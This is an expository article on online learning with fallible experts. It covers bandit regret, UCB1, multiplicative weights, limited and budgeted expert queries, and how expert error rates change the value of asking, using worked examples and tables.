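# Fallible human experts in online learning: how much to trust them, how often to ask, and what errors in either cost

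## Regret, consultation and the two ways of misjudging an expert

In online learning, a branch of machine learning, algorithms must act while they are still learning. In each round, an online learner picks an action, observes some of what follows, and adjusts its later choices. Websites use online learners to choose headlines, adverts and search results. The problem dates from work in the 1930s on medical trials, where each patient given the worse drug gets poorer treatment, but the result helps in treating the next.

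A learner can often ask a human expert for advice. A chemist can guess which mixture is worth making, or a physician which drug suits a patient, and a good guess avoids many failed attempts. But experts make mistakes, and the learner seldom knows beforehand how many. If it follows a poor expert too closely, its losses grow without limit, while if it ignores a good one, it makes errors that a question would have prevented. We can calculate the loss from each misjudgement once we have defined a few terms.

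### Rounds, feedback and regret

The simplest model of the learner's situation is the multi-armed bandit, whose name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) starts with a version that has K actions and T rounds. Each action has a fixed average reward between 0 and 1, which the learner doesn't know, and taking it yields a random reward around that average.

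What the learner sees after it acts greatly affects how hard the problem is. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the reward of the action it took. A doctor who prescribes one drug, for example, never learns how the same patient would have done on the other. Under full feedback, it sees the reward of every action, like an investor who buys one stock and can read the closing prices of them all. Bandit feedback is harder because the learner has to try actions that look inferior to find out whether they are. In a contextual bandit, the learner also sees only the reward of the action it took, but it observes a situation before choosing, such as the patient's age and symptoms. The best action may depend on the situation, so the learner looks for a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation.

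Regret is the total reward a learner loses relative to a stated benchmark. Researchers use it instead of total reward to measure success because some problems offer higher rewards than others. In the basic model, the benchmark is the action with the highest average reward. If m is that action's average reward and mₜ is the average reward of the action the learner took in round t, then regret R(T) is the sum of m − mₜ over rounds 1 to T.

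Some regret is unavoidable, so what matters is how fast it grows. If R(T) = 0.04·T, the learner loses 0.04 per round however long it runs. If R(T) = √(2T), the average loss is 0.14 per round after 100 rounds and 0.014 after 10,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. Regret that grows more slowly than T is called sublinear, and this is the formal sense in which a learner approaches the best achievable performance. The choice of benchmark is also important, because a learner can have no regret against a weak benchmark and still do badly. When only the final result counts, researchers use simple regret, which is the shortfall of the best option tried so far.

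A learner must divide its rounds between trying actions out and using what it knows. The crude way is to try every action equally often for a while and then stay with the one that did best. Even with the best length for the trial period, Slivkins's bound on the regret over T rounds grows roughly as T to the power 2/3. The upper confidence bound rule does better by choosing, in each round, the action whose value could be highest given the data. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) gave the standard version, UCB1, in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. The learner takes the average reward of each action so far, adds a margin that shrinks with the number n of times it has tried that action, and chooses the action with the largest sum. In Slivkins's presentation the margin is √(2 ln T / n). The learner may therefore choose an action because its average reward is high or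 because it has tried that action only a few times.

To prove that this works, suppose that every true average lies within one margin of the observed average, which happens with high probability. If the learner picks action a, then the upper bound of a is at least as high as that of the best action, which is at least the best action's true average, m. The true average of a is at most two margins below its upper bound, so the loss in this round is at most two margins. This is the confidence width of a, the difference between the highest and lowest values that the data so far allow. Widths shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action has been tried, and their sum over all rounds gives a regret of order √(KT log T) for K actions and T rounds. Another bound grows only as log T, but it has the gap between the actions in the denominator, so it is useless when the gap is tiny.

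Slivkins proves that every algorithm has regret of at least order √(KT) on some problem with K actions, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) credits an algorithm named MOSS with removing the leftover logarithm. So, up to constants, √(KT) is the best regret a learner can guarantee without advice, and advice is worth having if it lowers that regret.

### Asking and following

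A learner with access to an expert decides separately how often to ask and how far to follow the answer. It can ask in every round and give the answers almost no weight, or ask once and stick to the answer for good, so the number of consultations alone does not measure the expert's influence.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, built an algorithm on this distinction. Their learner predicts some quantity and can pay a fee for the prediction of an expert, which may be a person or another model. The learner does not have to use the expert's answer unchanged. It adds a correction that depends on how far the answer is from its own prediction, and it fixes the form of that correction before it pays.

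Suppose a forecaster is three degrees too warm on average, with a standard deviation of one degree, so the raw forecast has a mean squared error of 9 + 1 = 10. The learner's own prediction has a mean squared error of 4, and each consultation adds a fee of 1 to the loss. If the learner must use the forecast unchanged, asking gives a loss of 11 instead of 4, so it should never ask. If it can subtract three degrees from the forecast, asking gives a loss of only 1 + 1 = 2, so it should ask. Regret therefore depends on the benchmark. A learner that never asks has zero regret against the best rule that uses answers unchanged, but a regret of 2 per round against the best rule that corrects them.

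The learner has to learn the correction from experience, and early on the correction is bad, so a useful expert can look not worth consulting. If the learner then stops asking, it gets no further answers from which to improve the correction, and the misjudgement becomes permanent. Montreuil and colleagues handle this by bounding the total error from the unfinished correction and adding a bonus for experts whose corrected value could still turn out good, which is the upper confidence bound idea again. If their assumptions about the shape of the corrections and risks hold, regret grows no faster than √T·log(T+1). The benchmark is computed from the probabilities, but its expert and correction, like the learner's, must be chosen before the answer is revealed. The feedback is between bandit and full, because the learner sees the true outcome in every round but sees an expert's answer only when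 it consults that expert.

### Three models of a fallible expert

Nothing follows about the value of advice until one says in what way the expert is fallible. Three models cover most of the theory.

In the simplest model, a fallible expert is right with probability q, however easy or hard the question. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used part of this model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which trains agents from human comparisons of short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make some errors even when one clip is far better than the other. A random choice between two clips is wrong half the time, so this assumption sets a minimum error rate of 5%, however easy the comparison. Real error rates can be much higher. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), on learning from crowds of raters, cites an earlier study of human preference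 feedback with error rates between 12% and 37%, so an expert who is right 80% of the time is ordinary.

A Boltzmann-rational expert picks better actions more often, and the more so the larger the difference. For two options with values r₁ and r₂, the probability that the expert prefers option 1 is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

where β is the rationality number. At β = 0 the expert tosses a coin; as β goes to infinity the expert never errs. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for a good enough option: among all patterns of choice that reach a given average reward, this one assumes least about the person.

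If the expert is right 80% of the time when the options differ by 0.2, β is about 6.9. The same expert is right 97% of the time at a difference of 0.5 and only 59% of the time at 0.05. Most errors therefore occur when the options are close and a wrong choice loses little. The expected loss from following this expert never exceeds about 0.28/β per question, which here is 0.04. If the expert is instead right with a fixed probability q of 0.8, the expected loss keeps growing with the difference between the options and is already 0.1 at a difference of 0.5.

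The formula cannot represent an expert who is wrong more often than right, because for any β of zero or more, the expert picks the better option at least half the time. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites the Linda problem as a counterexample. Told about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, most people judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller, although both together cannot be more likely than one alone. No such β yields a majority for the wrong answer. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate how likely each human judgement is to reflect a bias, and they lower β for the suspect ones. This gives a biased answer less weight but cannot make it count as evidence for the opposite answer.

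A learner also cannot estimate β from the expert's choices alone. The formula contains only the product of β and the difference in value, so a careful expert facing small differences looks the same as a careless one facing large ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires a reward function known from another source.

The third model is the adversarial expert, who may give any answer, including the one that harms the learner most. Theorists like this model because a guarantee that holds under hostile advice also holds under errors made without malice, such as those caused by fatigue or prejudice, and under systematic errors nobody anticipated. But the model is pessimistic, so an algorithm designed for the worst expert may gain little from a decent one.

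### When an expert is worth following

If the average rewards of two actions differ by 0.2 and an expert names the better one 80% of the time, a learner that always follows the expert loses 0.2 in one round out of five. That is an average of 0.04 per round, or 400 over 10,000 rounds. A learner that relies on its own experience has a regret on the order of √(2T) over T rounds, ignoring constants, which is about 141 for 10,000 rounds. After only 100 rounds, however, the first learner has lost 4 and the second about 14. Their regrets are equal when 0.04T = √(2T), which happens at round 1,250 with both at 50, so this expert is worth following early but not late.

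A better expert moves the crossing, and quickly. Halving the error rate quadruples the number of rounds for which obedience pays.

| Expert is right | Loss per round if always followed | Loss over 10,000 rounds | Learning alone draws level at round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 400 | 1,250 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 95% | 0.01 | 100 | 20,000 |
| 99% | 0.002 | 20 | 500,000 |

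These estimates of when the crossing occurs are rough. Auer and colleagues prove a guarantee for UCB1 with explicit constants. For two actions with a gap of 0.2, it limits regret to 40·ln T + 0.86, or about 369 after 10,000 rounds, which would put the crossing near round 9,100. But this is an upper limit, and actual regret may be much lower. If the actions pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the older lower limit of Lai and Robbins, which holds only for long runs, is about 23 over the same number of rounds. The timing of the crossing is therefore very uncertain, but a crossing must occur because a straight line eventually overtakes any sublinear curve.

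A learner that can switch from following the expert to acting on its own should also do so sooner than the table suggests. The crossing point compares accumulated losses, but the decision to switch should depend on the loss in the next round. On the curve √(2T), that loss falls below 0.04 after about 310 rounds. If the learner has been learning from the rewards all along, it should switch at about that point.

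The learner can do better still, with the same expert and error rate, by treating the answers as evidence of which action is better. Suppose the two actions stay the same and the expert errs independently each time. The learner follows the expert for 25 rounds, at an expected loss of 1, and then commits to whichever action the expert named more often. The majority is wrong in fewer than 4 cases out of 10,000, and the total expected loss over 10,000 rounds stays below 2. This method fails if the expert repeats the same mistake every time. It may also fail in a contextual bandit, where each situation may be new, leaving no repeated answers to count. The learner must also know that the expert is right more often than not. If this expert were right 20% of the time, the majority would almost always point to the worse action, and the learner would lose 0.2 per round from then on.

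A learner that always obeys an expert with a fixed error rate has linear regret. Auer and colleagues observe the same of a learner that keeps choosing at random with constant probability, and the remedy is to lower that probability as the learner gains knowledge. The result also holds for a Boltzmann-rational expert, whose error rate is fixed for a given pair of actions. A rule that lets a human make the final decision in every round therefore has linear regret if the human's error rate is fixed, even if the rule has other advantages.

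Ignoring a good expert is a milder mistake. The learner's regret is at most what it would be if it learned alone, unless some mistakes are irreversible. In that case, even trying each action once, as UCB1 does, may be too risky. Here the learner's regret over 10,000 rounds is 141 instead of 2, but its performance still approaches the best achievable.

That reassurance depends on the learner seeing the rewards itself. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies a learner that mostly sees only the scores several evaluators give its actions, with occasional audits against the truth. Trusting an evaluator in situations where that evaluator is biased leads to linear regret. Distrusting a reliable one only slows learning, with regret of order √(T/ρ), where ρ is the share of good feedback the learner keeps. Keeping only a quarter of that feedback doubles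 regret, but a learner that keeps none of it cannot fall back on learning alone.

Without audits, they argue, no algorithm can avoid linear regret when biased evaluators form a majority in the situations that matter. If six advisers recommend one drug and four the other, the learner cannot tell from the recommendations which group is honest. The printed proof compares two worlds but keeps the biased reports the same in both, which would let a learner tell the worlds apart. The proof works if the biased evaluators can report differently in each world. Audits restore sublinear regret, apart from whatever bias the learner has agreed to tolerate, but they take time. If one round in a hundred is audited and the disputed region covers a tenth of all situations, the learner waits about 1,000 rounds for an audit in that region.

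## A panel of unknown experts when only a few can be asked

A learner with several experts can start without knowing which are reliable, then compare them and shift its trust towards those whose advice turns out well. The standard way to do this is the multiplicative weights method, which researchers in game theory, optimisation and machine learning discovered independently.

### Multiplicative weights

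Suppose N experts each recommend an action in every round, and the learner afterwards sees the loss of every recommendation, from 0 to 1. The learner first gives each expert a weight of 1. In each round, it picks one expert at random, with probability equal to that expert's share of the total weight, and follows the advice. After seeing the losses, it multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η·loss), using that expert's loss. The learning rate η is the trust parameter of this method because it sets how fast an expert loses influence.

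With η = 0.043, a loss of 1 cuts an expert's weight by about 4%. An expert with 50 more errors than a colleague has 12% of the colleague's weight, and one with 100 more errors has just over 1%.

The random choice matters because an adversary can exploit a predictable one. If two experts always disagree and the learner always follows the one with more weight, an adversary who knows this rule can make that expert wrong in every round. The learner then loses T over T rounds, while the better expert loses at most T/2.

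To bound the regret, we follow the total weight, which starts at N. In each round it shrinks by a factor equal to the average of exp(−η·loss) over the experts, weighted by the learner's own probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, says that this factor is at most exp(−η·l + η²/8), where l is the learner's expected loss in that round. If the learner's expected losses add up to L, the total weight after T rounds is at most N·exp(−ηL + η²T/8). But the total weight is also at least the weight of the best expert, which is exp(−ηL\*) if that expert lost L\* in all. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

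L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The first term is large when η is small, because the learner is slow to drop bad experts, and the second is large when η is large, because the learner reacts too much to chance. Their sum is smallest at η = √(8 ln N / T), which keeps the regret to at most √(T ln N / 2). For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, η is 0.043 and the bound is 107, or about 0.01 per round. Increasing the number of experts to 1,000 raises the bound only to 186.

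The proof assumes nothing about where the losses come from, so the bound holds for hostile experts. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) points out that it also holds for experts who adapt their advice to what has happened so far.

### Consulting a few experts per round

A hospital cannot ask 20 physicians about every patient, and it sees only the result of the treatment it gave. Seldin, Crammer and Bartlett posed this harder version as an open problem in 2013, and Kale (2013) solved it in *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice*. In each round, the learner may consult M of the N experts, chooses one of K actions, and receives bandit feedback.

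Kale's algorithm divides the experts into fixed groups of M and keeps a weight for every expert. In each round it draws a group with probability equal to the group's share of the total weight, asks its members, and follows one of them, also chosen at random by weight. It then uses the one loss it observes to estimate every expert's loss. For each group member who recommended the chosen action, the estimate is the observed loss divided by the probability of drawing this group and this action. For everyone else it is zero. If the probability was 1/4 and the loss was 1, the estimate is 4, but this happens only a quarter of the time, so the estimate is correct on average. The multiplicative weights update then uses these estimates in place of the true losses.

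The estimates are right on average but vary widely, and the variation adds to the regret. Kale shows that this variation depends on how many group-action pairs the algorithm could draw. There are N/M groups of M experts, and each group can name at most min(K, M) different actions, so there are at most min(K, M)·N/M pairs. This gives a regret bound of √(2·min(K, M)·N·T·ln N / M).

With 5 actions, 20 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound takes these values:

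| Experts asked per round | Questions over the whole run | Possible pairs | Bound without constant and logarithm | Full bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20 | 447 | 1,095 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 20 | 447 | 1,095 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 20 | 447 | 1,095 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 10 | 316 | 774 |
| 20 | 200,000 | 5 | 224 | 547 |

A learner that asks five experts instead of one needs 40,000 more answers and gets the same guarantee. It still takes one action per round and sees only that action's loss. If the five experts recommend five different actions, the learner can score only the expert whose action it took. When it asks more experts than there are actions (M > K), some experts must agree, and the learner can use one loss to score everyone who recommended the action it took. If it asks all 20 experts, an average of four recommend each of the five actions.

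No algorithm could do much better. Kale proves a lower bound using a problem in which one slightly better expert is hidden among others who all name actions at random, so the learner can find the good one only by following its advice and noticing slightly lower losses. On such a problem every algorithm has regret of at least order √(min(K, M/log K)·N·T / M), which also does not change with M when M is small. Kale gives a second algorithm that removes ln N from the upper bound, but its constants are so large that, with one expert asked per round, its bound is lower than the first algorithm's only for panels of more than 16 million experts.

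These are worst cases, in which the experts disagree as much as they can. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (2024) proves a smaller bound for experts who often agree, provided that the learner hears all of them. The size of the panel also matters little when the learner hears everyone. Slivkins's bound for that case is of order √(KT log N), so going from 20 experts to 40 raises it by 11%. When the learner asks one expert per round, the same change raises the bound by at least 41%.

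### When a second opinion pays

A second opinion is worth more when the outcome shows how good every answer was. For example, once a forecaster knows today's temperature, it can score every forecast it requested for today. For this kind of feedback, *Managing Self-Learning Experts under Per-Round Budget Constraints* (Latypov, Suvorikova and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound by Seldin and colleagues of order √(NT log N / M), where N is the number of experts, T the number of rounds and M the number of experts asked per round. With 20 experts and 10,000 rounds, this expression without the logarithm is about 447 when one expert is asked per round, 316 when two are asked and 200 when five are asked.

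Saad and Blanchard (2021), in *Fast rates for prediction with limited expert advice*, study a learner that consults experts and sees outcomes for T training rounds, then must settle on a way of predicting. They measure its excess risk, which is its expected loss on a new case beyond that of the best expert. They found that the excess risk can be of order 1/√T if the learner consults one expert per round, but is of order 1/T if it consults two. For 10,000 rounds, that is the difference between 0.01 and 0.0001, ignoring constants.

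The gain comes from averaging. If two forecasters say 18 and 22 degrees and the temperature is 20, each has a squared error of 4, but their average has none. In general, the squared error of an average of two forecasts is the average of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared distance between them. The algorithm asks all pairs of experts equally often and drops an expert once another has clearly done better in the rounds they shared. At the end it picks one of the remaining experts, finds the one whose predictions differ most from that expert's, and predicts the average of the two. If these two predict nearly the same thing, so do all the remaining experts, and the data are enough to rank them precisely. If the two are far apart, the gain from averaging makes up for not knowing which is better.

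The fast rate requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere, like squared error, and has limited steepness. The rounds must also be independent draws from one distribution. The learner must be able to use two experts both in training and in its final prediction, because Saad and Blanchard prove that with only one in either place the excess risk can stay at order 1/√T. The result therefore doesn't apply to choosing between two drugs, which can't be averaged. Large panels also need many rounds to benefit, since with N experts and T rounds the fast bound scales as N²/T and the slow one as √(N/T). For 20 experts, the fast bound becomes smaller after 8,000 rounds if we ignore logarithmic factors, but after more than 100,000 if we include them. Saad and Blanchard also prove fast rates for a fixed total of questions.

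### Learning from a handful of outcomes

Sometimes outcomes are harder to obtain than expert predictions. To protect vines from frost, a grower needs to know how cold it can get before the buds die, but measuring this takes field samples and laboratory work, so a season typically yields two to five measurements. *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors* (Goebel, Solow and colleagues, 2025) applies multiplicative weights to this problem. The experts are predictive models fitted to other grape varieties, not people. The learner predicts the weighted average of the models' predictions and changes the weights only on days with a measurement.

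With so few measurements, the theory guarantees almost nothing. For 17 experts and two scored rounds, the bound √(T ln N / 2) is 1.7, when the learner could not lose more than 2 anyway. The timing of the measurements therefore matters, and a missed day cannot be measured later. Goebel and colleagues take a measurement when the models with high weights disagree strongly. They divide the season into as many parts as there are measurements and use weather records from earlier years to set how much disagreement triggers one.

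On real data for eight grape varieties, the average prediction error was 1.58 with equal weights and no measurements. Two well-timed measurements lowered it to 1.51 and five to 1.49, while two evenly spaced ones raised it to 1.64. With a worse set of models, five measurements lowered the error from 1.63 to 1.54. The gains were larger in simulated crops. For nitrogen in maize fields, two measurements lowered the error from 3.87 to 2.39, and ten lowered it to 2.23. But for Pinot Gris, every method did worse with measurements than without. The learning rate was 1, so if one model's loss on a single measurement is 3 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other model falls to 5% of what it was. A good model can therefore lose most of its weight because of one unlucky day.

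Experts cannot make up for missing outcomes in a long run either. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sends each prompt to one of several language models and can have only m of its T rounds graded, by people or by a stronger model. If d numbers describe each prompt and a grading covers the answers of all the models, regret is of order dT/√m, and no algorithm can do better than order T√(d/m). With m fixed, both grow linearly in T, so only more gradings lower the average regret per round. Unlike the grower, this learner can go back and have an old prompt graded, and it picks the one that reduces its uncertainty most. If it could not go back, an adversary could fill the graded rounds with prompts that reveal nothing about the rest.

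### As good as the best member of a bad panel

The guarantee for multiplicative weights compares the learner only with the best expert on the panel. Suppose ten experts choose between two actions, each is wrong 40% of the time, and each error adds 1 to the loss. Over 10,000 rounds, the best expert's loss is about 4,000. A learner with a loss of 4,107 satisfies the guarantee, although it is wrong in 41% of rounds. Its regret against the correct action grows linearly with the number of rounds.

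The panel may be much more accurate than its best member. If the ten experts err independently, a majority vote with a coin toss for ties is wrong only 27% of the time and loses about 2,670. Liu and Etesami (2025), in *Online Mixture of Experts*, therefore use the best committee as the benchmark instead of the best expert. Their algorithm starts with everyone voting. It removes experts once the data show they are less accurate than others and the calculated accuracy of the vote is no lower without them. In a simulation with 20 experts, the best committee had nine members and was right 99.2% of the time, while the algorithm was right 98.0% of the time. The regret bound is of order N log T / ε², where ε is the smallest difference in accuracy between any two experts. In the simulation ε was 0.01, which makes the bound far larger than the number of rounds, but the measured regret was 546.

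Liu and Etesami calculate a committee's accuracy by multiplying the accuracies of its members, as if they erred independently. They argue that their guarantees still hold when errors are correlated, because the algorithm uses only individual accuracies. But the accuracy of a vote also depends on how often members make the same errors. For example, ten physicians who learned the same wrong rule at the same school vote no better than one of them.

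A panel's members can also be good at different things. Wei and colleagues cite a comparison of six language models in which the best one won on only 32% of prompts, so they measure regret against the best model for each prompt. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) likewise assumes that no expert is best in every situation, and measures its learner against a function that combines the experts' predictions.

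Human experts may also change their answers to gain influence. A forecaster who is 70% sure of rain might report 95% if bold forecasts are given more weight. The guarantee would still hold, but the benchmark would consist of distorted reports. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) presents algorithms under which an expert who cares only about influence in the next round does best by reporting honestly. On forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight, these algorithms had regret comparable to that of the classic ones.

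### Adding the learner's own policy

If all the experts make the same mistakes, no way of combining them will help, so the learner must add something to the panel that doesn't share those mistakes. The simplest addition is an imaginary expert for each action who always recommends it. With five actions, a panel of 10 grows to 15 and the bound rises from 107 to 116, but it now also holds against the best single action.

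When the best action depends on the situation, the learner can add its own learning policy to the panel. The panel then has 11 members, and the learner loses at most 110 more than the best of them. If the policy alone would lose 141 more than the correct action over 10,000 rounds, the learner loses at most 251 more. With only the ten poor experts, it could lose 4,107 more. Adding the policy works under full feedback because the policy can learn from every round, whether or not the learner followed it.

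Under bandit feedback, the policy learns only when the learner chooses it. A new policy makes many errors and loses weight, so the learner chooses it less often and it learns more slowly. If it needs 500 observations to become good and the learner chooses it once in 100 rounds, it needs 50,000 rounds. The usual regret guarantee doesn't rule out this failure, because it compares the learner with the losses the policy actually had, not those it would have had if chosen in every round. *Corralling a Band of Bandit Algorithms* (Agarwal, Luo and colleagues, 2016) constructs a problem with two learning algorithms in which every method of choosing between them has linear regret, even though one of the algorithms would have constant regret by itself.

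Agarwal and colleagues address this by requiring the algorithms to be stable. A learner that picks a policy with probability 1/50 multiplies the losses it reports to that policy by 50 to keep the average correct. Stability means that the policy's regret grows no faster than this factor. They show that most standard bandit algorithms meet the condition, some after a small change. Even then, multiplicative weights is a poor way to choose between policies, because it can make a policy's probability exponentially small. Forcing the learner to try every policy occasionally prevents this, but raises regret over T rounds to order T to the power 2/3, compared with √T for the best policy alone. For 10,000 rounds, that is 464 instead of 100. Their algorithm, CORRAL, uses an update that lowers probabilities much more slowly. Whenever a policy's probability reaches a new low, CORRAL also raises that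 policy's learning rate, so that its probability can recover quickly if the policy improves. This brings the regret close to that of the best policy run alone.

Human experts have the same problem if they find out only how their own advice worked. Singla, Hassani and Krause (2017), in *Learning to Use Learners' Advice*, prove that a learner cannot guarantee sublinear regret with such experts unless it coordinates with them. One bit per round is enough. The learner uses it to tell the chosen expert whether to learn from that round, which keeps the learner's choices from distorting the experience the expert learns from. If the expert's own regret grows as √T, the learner's grows as T to the power 2/3. If the experts were physicians, they would sometimes not be told how their patients fared, which would be hard to defend.

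Latypov and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing separately which expert the learner follows and which experts it trains. In their setting, the outcome shows how good any recommendation was, so an expert can learn from a round in which the learner followed someone else, but at most M experts can learn per round. The algorithm trains the M experts who could still turn out best, which are those with the lowest average loss so far after subtracting the improvement they might still make. Among these, it follows the one with the lowest cautious estimate of loss. Because that expert's latest update may be bad, the algorithm uses either an average of the expert's past decisions or one of them chosen at random.

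If each expert's own regret grows as √T, the total regret is of order √(NT/M), and Latypov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. They tested the algorithm on patient records for the blood thinner warfarin, with seven computer programs as experts and two trained per round. Its total loss was 6,604, compared with 6,589 for the best program. The algorithm must be given in advance a limit on how fast each expert's regret can grow, and such limits are available from theory for many programs but not for physicians.

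## Spending a fixed number of consultations

A limit on experts per round, like Kale's, still lets the learner ask in every round. Human experts more often have limited time for the whole run. If the reviewers at an online platform can check only 1,000 of 10,000 posts, each early check leaves one fewer for later, so the learner has to decide in which rounds to ask.

### An adviser who is never wrong

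A fixed number of questions can achieve the most when the adviser is always right. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, letting the learner make up to k best-action queries in T rounds. When the learner makes a query, the adviser tells it, before it acts, which action will have the lowest loss in that round. The paper's example is a platform that decides whether to flag each post as harmful and can ask human reviewers. After every round, the learner sees the losses of all n actions, whether or not it made a query. Regret is measured against the single action that is best over all T rounds. The regret from a round with a query can be negative, because the best action in that round may have a lower loss than the action that is best overall.

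The algorithm picks k rounds at random in advance. In those rounds it asks the adviser and takes the action the adviser names, and in the rest it uses multiplicative weights. The learning rate η has its usual size, of order √(ln n / T), when k is small, but the algorithm raises it to k/T when k is large.

To see why this helps, let M be the total loss of a learner that takes the best action in every single round, and let the best fixed action lose D more than that. Without questions, multiplicative weights loses at most (D + ln n/η)/(1 − η) more than M. Asking in a random k of the T rounds removes a share k/T of this excess, which leaves

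(1 − k/T) · (D + ln n/η) / (1 − η)

If η = k/T, the first factor cancels the denominator, and the learner loses at most D + (ln n)/η more than M. The best fixed action loses D more than M, so the regret is at most (ln n)/η = (T ln n)/k. Without questions, such a high learning rate would be a mistake, because the loss from overreacting to chance grows with D. But questions also reduce the loss by more when D is large, which cancels this growth.

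If we ignore the logarithm, the regret over T rounds with k questions is of order min(√T, T/k), because the ordinary bound for multiplicative weights is lower when k is small. For 10,000 rounds, √T is 100. With 100 questions, T/k is also 100, so the questions don't improve the bound, but 1,000 questions lower it to 10. With ten actions and the logarithm included, the bound is 107 without questions and 23 with 1,000, and the learner needs at least 215 questions to improve it.

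Russo and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. An adversary could try to make the answers worthless by giving two actions the same loss in almost every round, but then little noise would obscure the difference between them, and the learner would soon find the better one by itself.

The benchmark is weak in the moderation example, because the best fixed action is either to flag every post or to flag none. If few posts are harmful, a regret of 10 means only that the platform did nearly as well as it would have by flagging nothing.

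### What the learner sees when it doesn't ask

A platform also rarely finds out whether an unreviewed post was harmful. Russo and colleagues therefore study a second version, in which the learner sees losses only in the rounds where it asks. Regret in this version is of order min(T/√k, T²/k²), so 1,000 questions reduce it only to 100, the level a learner with full feedback reaches without asking anyone.

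They left open what happens under bandit feedback. Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries*, found that the regret then depends on whether the rewards of different actions are independent. If they are, the regret is of order min(T/k, √(T − k)), almost as good as under full feedback. If the rewards are correlated, it is of order √(T − k), the same as learning alone in the rounds without a question.

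For two actions and 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret compares as follows:

| Questions | Full feedback | Bandit feedback, independent rewards | Bandit feedback, correlated rewards | Losses visible only when asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 20 | 20 | 97 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 95 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 89 | 25 |

Suppose that two actions each give a reward of 1 about half the time and 0 otherwise, independently of each other. At least one of them gives 1 in about 75% of rounds, so each question adds about 0.25 to the reward from a fixed action, and 1,000 questions add about 250. That is more than the learner loses while it finds out which action is better. If the rewards hardly vary, questions add little, but the learner needs only a few trials to tell the actions apart. A simple algorithm exploits this by asking in the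 first k rounds, ignoring the rewards it sees there, and then running a version of the upper confidence bound rule whose margins shrink when an action's rewards vary little.

When the options' rewards are correlated, high variation no longer means that a question is valuable. Consider a vendor who can open one of two ice-cream stands each day. Both sell far more on hot days, but on any given day their sales differ only slightly. The vendor sees only the takings of the open stand, so changes in the weather make it hard to tell which stand is better. Yet asking an expert would gain the vendor only the slight difference in sales. With full feedback, the vendor could compare the two stands on the same day, and the effect of the weather would cancel out.

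In the problem Bacchiocchi and colleagues construct for their proof, each action is best in half of all rounds. The actions differ only in how far each falls short when it is not the best. The learner therefore cannot infer which action is better on average from knowing which is best in a given round. Correlated rewards are common in practice. For example, how well a patient does on either of two drugs depends on how ill the patient is.

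A learner that can ask in every round needs less information from each answer. *Online Learning and Bandits with Queried Hints* (Bhaskara, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that names two actions before each round and is told which will do better in that round. With full feedback and n actions, its regret is of order ln n, regardless of the number of rounds. With bandit feedback and independent rewards, its regret over T rounds is of order n² log T. But the learner asks one question per round, so 10,000 rounds take 10,000 questions.

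### What wrong answers cost

Bhaskara and colleagues also allow some answers to be wrong. For losses that are linear in the learner's choice, w wrong answers multiply the regret bound by √(w + 1). If 1,000 of 10,000 answers are wrong, the factor is about 32. If all of them are wrong, it is about 100, which is of the same order as √T, so even with a hostile adviser, the learner does roughly as well as it would alone.

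Russo and colleagues assume perfect answers and leave the case of an adviser who errs as an open problem. *Online Convex Optimization with Sublinear Noisy Probes* (2026) has since studied noisy answers to a limited number of questions. A rough calculation, which is not in Russo and colleagues' paper, bounds the loss that wrong answers can add. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so each wrong answer adds at most 1. If the learner asks k questions, follows every answer, and a share e of the answers is wrong, the errors add at most e·k. At e = 0.1 and k = 1,000, that is up to 100, enough to cancel the whole gain from asking.

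The sum T/k + e·k gives these bounds for 10,000 rounds:

| Questions | No wrong answers | 1% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 101 | 110 |
| 316 | 32 | 35 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 110 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 25 | 205 |

Asking a fallible adviser more questions is therefore not always better. The sum is smallest at k = √(T/e), where it equals 2√(eT). The best number of questions is about 316 for an adviser who is wrong 10% of the time and 1,000 for one who is wrong 1% of the time. If a quarter or more of the answers are wrong, no number of questions brings the bound below 100, which is the bound for a learner that never asks.

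These figures assume that every mistake is as bad as possible. The Boltzmann-rational expert who is right 80% of the time when the difference is 0.2 loses at most 0.04 per question on average. Asking this expert a thousand questions therefore adds at most 40 to the bound, bringing it to 50, so asking is still worthwhile even if more than a tenth of the answers are wrong.

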